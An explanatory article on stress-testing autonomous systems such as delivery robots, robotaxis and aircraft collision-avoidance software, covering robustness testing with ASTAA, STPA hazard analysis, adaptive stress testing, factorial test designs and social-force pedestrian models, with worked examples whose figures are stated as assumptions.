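# Stress-testing autonomous systems against crowds, manipulation, misinformation and operator overload

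## What a socio-technical stress test is

A stress test puts a system under harsher conditions than those of ordinary use to find out how it behaves and where it fails. The entry on *Stress Testing* in the Open Risk Manual, a reference work on risk management, applies the term to physical, digital and financial systems. Car makers can spare a car to crash, but testers have no spare copy of a bank, so they work through a hypothetical scenario instead.

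Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose actions without a person directing each one. They include robotaxis, delivery robots, trading systems and AI agents built on language models. Engineers have long stress-tested the software inside such systems. But the systems also work among people, who get in their way, trick them, pass on false reports and leave their requests for help unanswered. Any of these can make a system fail even when nothing in it is broken. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* states more generally that developers necessarily build and deploy these systems inside complex human, social and organisational systems.

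A socio-technical stress test raises pressure from people, organisations or information until the whole system, humans included, degrades or fails. This is a working definition, as no standard appears to define the phrase. The stressor is the condition testers deliberately make worse, such as the density of a crowd or the rate of requests to operators. The failure threshold is the level of the stressor at which performance drops below a limit the testers set beforehand. Testers keep raising the stressor until the system degrades or fails because a pass at the expected crowd size does not show whether five more people would have pushed performance below the limit.

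### Robustness testing and ASTAA

The nearest established method is robustness testing, which feeds a system faulty inputs and checks whether it still behaves correctly. A well-documented example for robots is ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), a tool from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center that does robustness testing despite its name. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte et al., 2018) describes five years of work with the tool on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air.

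The software in a robot usually consists of components that send each other messages. For example, a sensor driver publishes a speed and a planner publishes a route. Koopman (2018), who helped develop ASTAA, describes it as an injector that alters these messages and a monitor that checks for problems. A tester first describes the message types and specifies the system's safety rules, or invariants, such as "the robot must not move while the emergency stop is on". ASTAA then generates test cases, each a list of instructions of the same form: for all messages of type A on channel X between two times, set field f to value v. The values come from a dictionary of values known to cause failures, including infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation).

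ASTAA deliberately leaves most of the traffic unchanged. A robot's software runs in a loop of sensing and acting, and a wholly invented stream of messages would break that loop. Many faults also appear only after the robot has started up, or some time after the bad value went in. Hutchison and colleagues could classify 133 bugs by whether they needed the surrounding unaltered messages, and 74 did.

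The tester gets a log of each crash, hang or broken safety rule. Where the system allows replay, the tool also tries to cut the log down to the few messages that caused the failure. One robot under test compared its speed with a limit. Any such comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false, so when the speed reading became NaN, the software didn't detect that the robot was over the limit, and the robot sped up indefinitely. One bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs.

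A robot can speed up without its software crashing, which is why the safety rules matter so much. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues examined an unmanned ground vehicle with a proper safety specification. Of its 27 bugs, 22 were caught only by the rule checks. The 2018 paper covers mostly prototypes and does not compare ASTAA with other ways of testing, but these bug counts still make it hard to argue that the software can skip this stage.

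ASTAA varies the contents of messages but not what people do, although Hutchison and colleagues list the unpredictable behaviour of surrounding humans among the difficulties that robots face. Even when they tested software for driving vehicles remotely, the method acted on messages and not on the person at the controls. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, suggest robustness testing as a way to deal with unusual situations and "unknown unknowns", but the testing they describe varies data, using random combinations of valid and exceptional values from a dictionary.

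The test also does not cover the organisation that receives the report. In one project, ASTAA found an input that could make a robot arm swing into its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they triggered the same fault by accident and wrecked an expensive part of the arm.

### One delivery robot, two tests

Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along pavements at up to 6 km/h, and one remote operator looks after it and nineteen others. All figures for this robot are assumptions.

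In the robustness test, the tester replaces the robot's speed reading with NaN ("not a number") for two seconds while the robot crosses a side road in simulation. The controller compares NaN with the limit, gets "false" and keeps accelerating. The monitor takes the true speed from the simulator, records 9 km/h and logs a violation. The repair is a small check that rejects any reading that is not a number and stops the robot. When the tester runs the case again, the robot stops and passes the test. Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks on single values would have prevented 58 of the bugs in their collection.

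The repaired robot then goes out to a pavement beside a football ground, where eight volunteers stand around it and film it. Its sensors correctly detect that it has no free path, so it stops and sends a request to the operator. The operator is busy with other robots and answers after four minutes. By then a man with a pushchair has stepped into the road to get past. No program has crashed, no message has contained an impossible value, and the robot has stayed within its speed limit.

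The two methods differ mainly in what the tester varies. The stop that passed in simulation starts the trouble on the pavement. A monitor could check a better safety rule, such as "do not block a pavement for more than a minute", but it would detect no violation unless the test also included a crowd and a busy operator.

Robustness tests still have the advantage of being cheap and repeatable. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* notes that field conditions are usually hard to control and replicate, which makes it difficult to compare one software version with the next. Testing with people adds to the problem because no crowd behaves the same way twice. It makes sense to run robustness tests first, if only because a robot that accelerates on a bad reading would be unsafe around volunteers.

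### Where the system may operate, and how it stops

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, mentions geography, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic features. The delivery robot's domain might be dry pavements in four districts in daylight. The draft's list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention crowd behaviour or the number of operators free to help, so the robot outside the football ground was formally still within its domain.

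Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a distant human gives a system without continuously controlling it. For example, a remote assistant may tell a vehicle that it can go round a parked lorry. Under California's draft rules, someone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver. The state has since adopted its new rules, which include training requirements for both jobs, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

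Assigning a person to a role does not guarantee that they will help. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the widely cited standard SAE J3016, defines human roles by the design of the system rather than by what people actually do. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. That is reasonable for a classification, but a stress test has to measure actual performance, because an operator who takes four minutes to answer still holds the role on the organisation chart.

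A fallback mode is a reduced way of operating that a system enters when normal operation is no longer justified. A delivery robot, for example, might slow to walking pace or refuse new deliveries. Road-vehicle rules use "fallback" more narrowly, for the response after a vehicle fails or leaves its operational design domain. When even reduced operation is not justified, an automated vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) lists mechanical breakdown and leaving the operational design domain among the reasons for ending a trip this way.

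Where the vehicle should stop is less clear. Proposed guidance on the United Nations rules for automated driving, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, allows end states from a halt in the traffic lane to the nearest parking spot. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions, because systems degrade in different ways. If any stop were acceptable, a vehicle that could only halt in its lane would always succeed. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore separates the condition a vehicle can attain from the one the public may expect of it. The expected condition takes into account the road and the vehicle, but not the limits of the automated driver. If a broken driveshaft strands a car in its lane, the lane is the best anyone could expect. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors,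 the car may also have to stop in its lane, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, so the automated driver has failed.

The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot that stops in the middle of the pavement. If the crowd has pinned it in place, it could not be expected to do better. But if it had room to back up against a wall and only lacked an operator's permission to do so, the system is at fault.

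### Five pressures, and how they combine

These tests cover crowds, manipulation, false information, operator overload and unexpected context. Crowds obstruct a system or hide things from it, usually without meaning harm. Manipulation is intentional, as when a teenager steps in front of a robot to make it stop, or an attacker uses prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. People can give false information in good faith, as when a resident reports that an open street is closed. Amplification occurs when the system's response gives a false claim more reach or effect.

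Operator overload ends in saturation, when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Unexpected context means a situation the designers did not foresee, or foresaw only for one vehicle at a time. It often brings common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a trigger, a component or a rule. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, for example, dark traffic lights left robotaxis waiting for confirmation from remote staff.

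One pressure easily produces another. Suppose someone posts, as a joke, that the delivery robots are giving away food. People gather round them, the robots stop, and twenty requests for help reach one operator within a few minutes. The robots then stay stopped for longer, which attracts more onlookers and leads to more requests. The service breaks down because the operator is overloaded, although false information started the problem. Trading systems can fail in a similar way without a physical crowd. One program sells on a false headline, the price falls, and other programs treat the fall as confirmation.

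So a system can pass five separate tests and still fail in use. For example, a robot may cope with a crowd as long as an operator answers within ten seconds, but the crowd may slow the operator beyond that limit. To find the cause of a failure, testers should still raise one stressor at a time, but they should keep a realistic load on the rest of the system. If the operator is idle and waiting for the one robot under test, the result will look better than it would in use.

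### The test cycle

Testers begin by drawing the system boundary, and people have disputed for some time whether the operator belongs inside it. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) raise the question and concede that it has no easy answer. Frizell et al. (2024), who apply lessons from cars to a highly autonomous warship, add that any boundary is somewhat subjective and may shift later, and that a system thought to need no human intervention may turn out to need it. A workable rule is to include everyone and everything whose action or delay could change the outcome. For the delivery robot, that means the operator's desk, the network link and the people on the pavement, but probably not the shop that packed the groceries.

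The testers next choose a stressor, using hazard analysis (a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm) to help narrow the options. Here the stressor is the number of people around the robot, while the operator handles an ordinary load of other requests. Before the first run, the testers then set the acceptable limit, which is that the robot may not block the pavement for longer than 60 seconds. They set it in advance because testers who choose a limit afterwards tend to make it just loose enough for the system to pass.

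They raise the pressure in steps, run the test several times at each step, and record the longest blockage. The original fallback is to stop and wait for the operator. The figures below are assumed, like the rest.

| People around the robot | Longest blockage, original fallback | Longest blockage, revised fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 s | 15 s |
| 4 | 40 s | 25 s |
| 6 | 150 s | 35 s |
| 8 | 240 s | 50 s |
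| 10 | not run | 110 s |

With the original fallback, the failure threshold is six people, to the nearest step. Testers should record how performance declined as the crowd grew to that size, and keep recording until the system has recovered. In the run with eight people, the crowd left after three minutes, but the robot stood on the empty pavement for another minute because its request was still in the queue. A tester who stopped recording when the crowd left would have missed this delay.

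The team now changes the fallback. If no answer comes within 15 seconds, the robot reverses slowly to the wall, provided the way is clear, and waits there. The team also raises the threshold from six people to ten. That may not be enough outside a football ground, and a robot reversing in a crowd can hit someone behind it, so the team repeats every step of the crowd test, including those the robot passed before. Because the reversing routine is new software, it also has to go through the corrupted-sensor tests before any volunteer stands near the robot.

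## Choosing the scenarios

The delivery robot's testers could easily choose a stressor because people gather outside a football ground every week. A robotaxi that works all over a city can meet far more situations than anyone could test, and the dangerous ones may need several small things to go wrong together. Testers can use two methods to look for them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that a group does on paper, working back from the harm to its causes. Adaptive stress testing is a computer search that runs a simulator thousands of times to find the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure.

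STPA can cover a dispatcher or a company rule that no simulator contains, but it does not show which causes are likely. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by likelihood, but only those caused by disturbances built into the simulator. It therefore makes sense to do STPA first and use it to decide what the simulator has to include.

### STPA: a robotaxi at a fire

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA on the view that safety is largely a matter of control. People and programs give each other instructions and get information back. An accident can happen when the instructions or the information go wrong, even if every part works.

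In this invented example, an empty robotaxi turns into a street at night just after a fire crew has arrived. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent: injury or death, a fire that spreads because the crew cannot reach it, and damage to the crew's equipment. They then name the states that could lead to those losses, such as the robotaxi blocking a fire engine's path or driving into the area where the crew is working.

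Next they draw who controls whom as a set of boxes joined by arrows. The table below has one row for each arrow.

| Who acts | On whom | Action | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Dispatcher | Reports by radio that hoses block the street | Acknowledgement |
| Dispatcher | Remote assistant | Asks the company to keep its vehicles out | Acknowledgement |
| Remote assistant | Vehicle | Approves a path, suggests another or tells it to wait | Camera pictures, position, requests for help |
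| Firefighter | Vehicle | Signals by hand or shouts | The vehicle's movements and lights |
| Firefighter | Bystanders | Sends people back | Whether they move |
| Bystanders | Vehicle | Stand in its way or wave it on | The vehicle's movements and lights |

The diagram includes bystanders, even though they have no authority over the vehicle, because its software may respond to a stranger's wave as it would to a firefighter's.

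The diagram has no arrow from the firefighter to the remote assistant. A firefighter who wants the car to back up five metres can gesture at it, or radio the dispatcher, who then has to contact the company. Relaying such a short message through the dispatcher is slow, and the analysts have found this problem without running any tests.

The third step is to list unsafe control actions. STPA has a standard set of ways in which an action can be unsafe, and the analysts apply each of them to each arrow. For the remote assistant's approval of a path, they might write:

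| How the action is unsafe | At the fire |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The assistant approves a path with a hose lying across it |
| Nobody gives it when the situation needs it | The assistant approves no way out while the car blocks a fire engine |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant approves a path that was clear a minute ago |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval stays valid after the crew has closed the street |

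Finally, the analysts work out the causes, including why a competent assistant would approve a path with a hose across it. The camera may not show a flat, wet hose in the dark, or the dispatcher's notice may have gone to another desk. The vehicle's software may have classified the fire engine as a parked lorry and sent a routine request to go round it, which an assistant with eleven other requests waiting may approve without checking it closely. The analysts also have to consider why a correct instruction might have no effect. The connection may drop just as the assistant tells the car to wait, or the firefighter may signal "stop" while a bystander behind him waves the car on.

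Testers can turn most of these causes into stressors. They can delay the closure notice by one minute, then two, then five. They can add requests to the assistant's queue, or increase the number of people who give the car contradictory signals. The limits come from the losses. For example, the car must not hold up a fire engine for more than 60 seconds.

STPA is less specific about what happens when a machine gives a person information that is correct but useless. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a related method for this. They draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where one passes something to the other, and go through a list of ways that exchange can fail. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure.

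Larwood and his co-authors use the example of an imaginary AI system that recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller. Its recommendation may change every few seconds or take too long to understand. After this happens a few times, the controller may ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. A designer could easily miss the second reaction, because acceptance looks like success in a log. The same questions apply to the requests that reach a robotaxi's remote assistant. Larwood and his co-authors work for a consultancy and illustrate the method without testing it, so it is unclear how many real failures it would catch.

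The results of both methods depend on who takes part. A group of software engineers might never think of the hose, which would occur to a firefighter at once. The lists also grow quickly. Six arrows, each with four ways to be unsafe, give 24 combinations before anyone has written down a cause, and the list doesn't show which to test first.

### The most likely path to failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced adaptive stress testing as a way to test software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account with more experiments.

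The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step, an ordinary simulator draws random values, called disturbances, for whatever the system does not control, such as the wind, the noise in a sensor or a pedestrian's next movement. In adaptive stress testing, a program selects the disturbances instead, using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which each attempt receives a numerical reward.

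Finding a failure of some kind is often easy. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. They therefore look for the failure that needs the least unlikely sequence of disturbances. The objective is to

maximise log *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) + log *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

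Here *x*₀ is the disturbance at the first step, *s*₀ is the state of the simulation at that moment, and *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Reinforcement learning adds rewards rather than multiplying them, so the formula uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sequence with the largest sum also has the largest product, because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm's convexity, but the argument doesn't need convexity.

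Suppose the robotaxi could drive over a fire hose in two ways. The first happens only if smoke hides the firefighter's signal, the closure notice arrives late and the assistant approves the path without checking it closely. The second requires only a brake failure. The probabilities of these events are assumed.

| What has to happen | Probability | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Three disturbances at 0.2 each | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | −1.61 − 1.61 − 1.61 = −4.83 |
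| One disturbance at 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The search ranks the three ordinary mishaps above the brake failure because all three happening together is eight times as likely. A team that ranked scenarios by how many things had to go wrong would have reversed the order. Adding disturbances does eventually make a scenario less likely than the brake failure. Four disturbances at 0.2 each have a joint probability of 0.0016, which still ranks above the brake failure, but a fifth lowers the probability to 0.00032, which ranks below it.

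Multiplying 0.2 by itself is correct only if the three events are independent, and at a fire they probably aren't. A large fire produces more smoke, keeps the dispatcher busy and stops other robotaxis, which then send requests to the same assistants. If the probability of the late notice is 0.6 once there is heavy smoke, and that of the careless approval is 0.5 after that, the chain has a probability of 0.06. The formula can handle this because each probability depends on the current state, but whoever builds the model has to include the size of the fire in that state.

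### How the reward works

The reward has three parts. Each step before the end of a run adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which penalizes less likely disturbances more heavily. A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus, while one that ends without a failure incurs a penalty based on the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. For the robotaxi, this could be the number of metres between the front wheels and the hose.

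In the simplest version, from 2015, Lee and colleagues set the bonus to zero and the penalty for a harmless run to minus infinity. This represents the objective accurately but gives the search no guidance, because a run in which the robotaxi stops a hand's width from the hose scores the same as one in which it never enters the street. They added the miss distance so that the search could concentrate on near misses.

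The bonus has to be large. Suppose it is zero, and on an ordinary night the robotaxi stops two metres from the hose after three steps, each with a probability of 0.8. That run scores −0.67 for the steps and −2 for the distance, a total of −2.67. The run in which the car crushes the hose scores −4.83, so the search would return the near miss as its best result. With a bonus of 100, the crushed hose scores 95.17 and ranks first.

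The bonus does not depend on how bad the failure is. If the testers define failure as "the car hits something at the fire scene", the bonus is the same for a bent traffic cone as for an injured firefighter, and the cone is probably easier to hit. Running a separate search for each loss on the STPA list is safer.

### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the one in service. They had it only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. A random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed, so the search selected seeds. To return to an earlier moment in a run, it replayed the seeds that had led there.

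They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through computer Go. It builds a tree of choices and returns more often to branches that have scored well, but still occasionally tries neglected ones. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The search found such an event in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The 18% does not measure how often the system fails in service, because the encounters began in dangerous positions and the search then selected unfavourable disturbances. In one of the large sets of random simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in fewer than two encounters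 in 10,000. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so they cannot be counted as safe.

The individual failures were more useful than the count. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude in the five seconds between a pilot receiving an instruction and reacting to it. An aircraft told to climb when it was the higher of the two was by then the lower, so it climbed towards the other one. In some encounters between three aircraft, the systems coordinated in pairs and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. An aircraft in that position normally flies level and lets the others go round it, but here all three flew level. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses rather than quirks of the simulator.

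Near collisions with a single cause were very rare. Usually a turn, a change of height and the pilot's delay had to coincide.

The team also ran the search on two systems at once, rewarding a failure in the system under test and penalising one in the other. From 2,700 starting situations, this search found 28 sequences where ACAS X had a near collision and the older system did not. With the roles reversed, it found 39. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the older system's failures were also more varied. For the delivery robot, such a search could look for cases where the revised fallback reverses into someone but the original, which stays put, does no harm.

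### A recent application to ships

Researchers have since used the method on cars and, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, on a collision-avoidance prototype for small drones. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to a ship that has to avoid two others. Their program gives each of the other two ships up to five new waypoints, rather than steering it directly, and limits how sharply its course may bend, so that the ships move more like real traffic.

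Sitorus and colleagues trained the program five times on 100 traffic situations, with each run taking about five days. On average, it produced a collision in 66.8 of the 100 situations. The program had a memory of earlier observations, which should help when a simulator hides part of its state. But a version without memory averaged 65.2 and did better in three of the five runs, so the benefit looks small. They measured these scores on the training situations, and success in new ones may be lower.

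Another of their experiments matters more for testers who keep a library of old tests. The ship normally avoids others by turning to starboard. When the team changed this to port and left everything else alone, the collision rate of one trained program fell from 68 to 19. The rate fell because the program had learned to exploit a turn to starboard. After further training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 situations with either of them, so the earlier drop made the change look safer than it was. Testers who change a fallback mode should therefore run the search again, because replaying old failures mainly shows that those particular failures are gone.

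The collision rates are a poor guide to modern ships because the avoidance software was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time. To measure likelihood, Lee and colleagues used a model of how pilots fly, with data from radar records. Sitorus and colleagues substituted a bell-shaped curve of their own choice that favours small changes of course. They also rewarded ships for heading towards a collision. This produced smooth paths to failure, and it is hard to say whether an ordinary captain would ever follow one.

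### When the probabilities are wrong

The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it, and for human behaviour these are often guesses. In the aircraft simulator, pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The search therefore could not find collisions caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction or took twelve seconds to react. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, list variability in pilot performance among the uncertainties built into this kind of validation.

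A model can also overestimate how likely an event is. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore expect some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results to be even rarer than the model predicts.

Even where they had good data, their figures do not show how often a failure will happen. For example, one near collision had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which indicates how likely that exact path is compared with other paths in the same model.

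Fire scenes have no data comparable to a national archive of radar tracks, so testers have to guess the probabilities. Suppose they estimate 0.2 for each of the three mishaps. If the true figure is 0.1, an error that seems quite possible for the behaviour of a tired assistant, the joint probability is 0.001, the same as for the brake failure. Below 0.1, the brake failure is more likely. Testers can check for this by halving and doubling each estimate. If that changes which of two scenarios is more likely, the team should test both rather than argue about the order.

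Deliberate attackers are a harder problem, because they do not follow a fixed distribution. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand stands in front of a robotaxi with a raised palm, and the car stops for as long as the palm stays up. A person who wants to hold up the car will do this every time, so the one-in-a-thousand rate does not apply to him. If the company changes the software, he will try something else, possibly something that no pedestrian has ever done. A search for the most likely failure would rank his most effective moves last, because ordinary pedestrians rarely or never make them.

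It is better to leave attackers out of the probability model. The search can still assign probabilities to the weather, the traffic and ordinary bystanders, and let the attacker do anything within set limits on money, time and access.

### Searching without probabilities

Some search methods do not use probabilities. Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, combine a search with fault injection (deliberately introducing errors into a working system), as in ASTAA. They choose the errors with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful test cases, alters and recombines them, and repeats this over many generations. The algorithm varies the scenario and the injected fault together, and favours cases that are severe and different from one another.

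In the simulated test, a military vehicle followed another one while an attacker interfered with its GPS. The attacker could block the signal, shift the reported position by a fixed distance or make it drift slowly. In the algorithm's last generation, a shift of 1.1 metres together with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure. An error of that size would not look suspicious on its own. The algorithm also compared each run with one that had no fault. This comparison can show that a vehicle completed its route but drove much worse than usual, which a pass-or-fail result would hide.

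Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, looked for a variety of crashes. They simulated two small racing cars and made the opponent drive 20% slower or faster from one second to the next. Random changes produced many crashes, but a lot of them were at the same early bends, so the team grouped crashes by location and counted each group once. For one of the five driving programs they tested, a guided search found 52 distinct crashes, compared with 21 from random changes.

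Testers can count problems the same way outside racing. If a search returns 300 runs in which the robotaxi blocks a fire engine, and the remote assistant's queue is too long in all of them, the team has found one problem.

### Combining stressors

A search needs a simulator and thousands of runs. With real vehicles and volunteers, the team may manage only a few dozen runs, so it has to plan the combinations in advance. A factorial design tests every combination of a few chosen levels of each stressor. Three stressors at two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs.

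For the fire scene, the team picks the size of the crowd, the timing of the closure notice and the load on the remote assistants. It measures how long the robotaxi blocks the fire engine, with 60 seconds as the limit. All the results are assumed.

| Run | Crowd | Closure notice | Load on assistants | Blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | On time | Light | 15 s |
| 2 | Large | On time | Light | 25 s |
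| 3 | Small | Late | Light | 30 s |
| 4 | Small | On time | Heavy | 25 s |
| 5 | Large | Late | Light | 45 s |
| 6 | Large | On time | Heavy | 130 s |
| 7 | Small | Late | Heavy | 45 s |
| 8 | Large | Late | Heavy | 150 s |

A team that varied one stressor at a time would do only runs 1 to 4. It would find that a large crowd adds 10 seconds, a late notice 15 and a heavy load 10. Adding these to the 15 seconds of run 1 gives an estimate of 50 seconds for the worst case, which is within the limit, but the worst case actually takes 150 seconds.

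Most of the difference comes from an interaction, where the effect of one stressor depends on the level of another. A large crowd adds 10 or 15 seconds when the assistants' load is light and 105 seconds when it is heavy. In a small crowd the car can usually find its own way out, so the assistants' workload hardly matters. In a large crowd it needs an assistant's approval, and the request has to wait its turn. The late notice adds 15 to 20 seconds regardless of the other conditions, so it can be fixed separately.

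If each stressor has two levels, every new stressor doubles the number of runs, so testing all combinations of ten would take 1,024. When people are involved, each combination also needs repeats before anyone can have much confidence in the result. Sitorus and colleagues mention fractional designs, which use only some of the combinations, as one way to sample a large space. They add that full coverage becomes infeasible when many variables interact.

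A fractional design takes fewer runs but can lead the team to blame the wrong cause. If the team does only runs 2, 3, 4 and 8, the two runs with a late notice average 90 seconds and the two with a timely one average 25, so the late notice appears to add 65 seconds. In the full design it adds about 19 on average. With only those four runs, the team cannot separate the effect of the notice from the joint effect of crowd and load, and it might spend its money on a faster link to the dispatcher when it needed more assistants. A fractional design is still useful for ruling out stressors in a first round, as long as the team then tests the remaining ones in a full design.

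Two levels are also too few to locate a failure threshold. Run 6 shows that the system fails somewhere between a small crowd and a large one when the assistants are busy. To find the threshold, the team keeps the assistants busy and adds people in steps, as in the test outside the football ground.

### A scenario record

Whoever finds a scenario should record it so that another team can repeat it and tell later whether it still applies. The record below is based on run 6 and includes assumed details.

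| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | A label, and the versions of the software and the simulator | Fire-06, vehicle software 4.2, simulator 1.9 |
| Origin | The analysis, search or incident that produced the scenario | STPA: the assistant approves no way out while the car blocks a fire engine |
| Loss | The harm that could follow | The fire spreads because the crew cannot reach it |
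| Boundary | The people, systems and organisations in the test | Vehicle, remote assistants, dispatcher, fire crew, bystanders |
| Starting conditions | Everything that is the same in each run | Night, dry road, car 30 m from the fire engine |
| Stressor and steps | What the team makes worse, and by how much | Crowd of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 people |
| Background load | The level of the other stressors | Twelve requests already waiting for two assistants |
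| Disturbances | Their order and timing, with random seeds for simulated runs | Crowd closes in after 20 s; seed 4417 |
| Likelihood | The estimate, where it comes from, and whether the ranking survives halving and doubling | 0.04, a guess by two fire officers; ranking changes at 0.02 |
| Deliberate action | What an attacker may do, in place of a likelihood | None in this scenario |
| Limit | The worst acceptable result, as agreed before the first run | Fire engine blocked for no more than 60 s |
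| Measurements | What to record, and when to stop recording | Length of blockage, assistant's response time; until the queue is back to normal |
| Stop rule for live runs | When the safety officer ends the run | Anyone comes within 1 m of the moving car |
| Result | Every run, including those that passed | 25 people: 130 s, failed |
| Repeat when | The changes that make the result out of date | New fallback, fewer assistants, different request screen |

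## Testing behaviour in crowds

A crowd test must specify how people move as well as how many there are, because 25 people walking past a robotaxi test it differently from 25 people standing around it to film. Testers choose a model of pedestrian movement, calibrate it on recordings of real people and raise the density until the system exceeds its limit. They then add people who react to the machine, and finally confirm the findings with volunteers. Most of this happens in simulation because testing for collisions on a street packed with volunteers would be irresponsible.

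This section's main example is a robotaxi that has to cross a footpath to leave a stadium car park after a match. The figures in the example are assumptions.

### How simulated pedestrians walk

One of the most prominent pedestrian models is the social force model, which dates from 1995. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces were pushing and pulling him. The forces are not physical. They represent his motives, such as getting to the station or keeping away from strangers. In simplified form,

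acceleration = (desired velocity − actual velocity) / τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random variation.

The first term brings the walker back to the speed and direction he wants. The relaxation time τ, 0.5 seconds in the simulations, sets how quickly he does this. A stationary walker who wants to move at 1.34 m/s, the average desired speed, accelerates at 1.34 / 0.5 = 2.68 m/s².

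Repulsion falls off quickly with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's values, a person standing *r* metres in front of the walker slows him by 7e^(−*r*/0.3) m/s², which is about 0.25 at one metre and 2.6 at 30 centimetres. The zone of repulsion around a moving person is an ellipse pointing in the direction of travel, because walkers leave each other room for the next step. People outside the walker's 200-degree field of view have half the usual effect.

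Simulated walkers heading the same way form lanes, about four on a path ten metres wide, although no rule in the simulation requires it. At a narrow door, people from one side pass through until the pressure of those waiting opposite stops them, and then the direction changes. Real crowds also form lanes and alternate direction at narrow doors. A robot that stops in such a doorway could hold up people going both ways.

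In Helbing and Molnár's model, pedestrians can be drawn to friends, street artists and window displays, and the attraction fades as people lose interest. A stranded robot that people want to film could be modelled the same way. Helbing and Molnár left attraction out of their simulations for simplicity, so testers who want a crowd to gather have to add it back and find values for it.

### Where the model fails

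Suppose a simulated walker heads straight for a stopped delivery robot, which the simulator treats as another pedestrian. With the values above, the force driving him forward equals the repulsion from the robot when their centres are 29 centimetres apart. If the robot is 60 centimetres wide, the walker's centre is then inside it. He also overshoots this point, then steps backwards and sways for a while before settling.

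The swaying would disappear if τ were no more than about 0.056 seconds. But the walker's forward acceleration would then be about 24 m/s², while the repulsion never exceeds 7 m/s², so he would walk straight through the robot. Much stronger repulsion would stop him, but no real pedestrian reaches walking speed in about a twentieth of a second.

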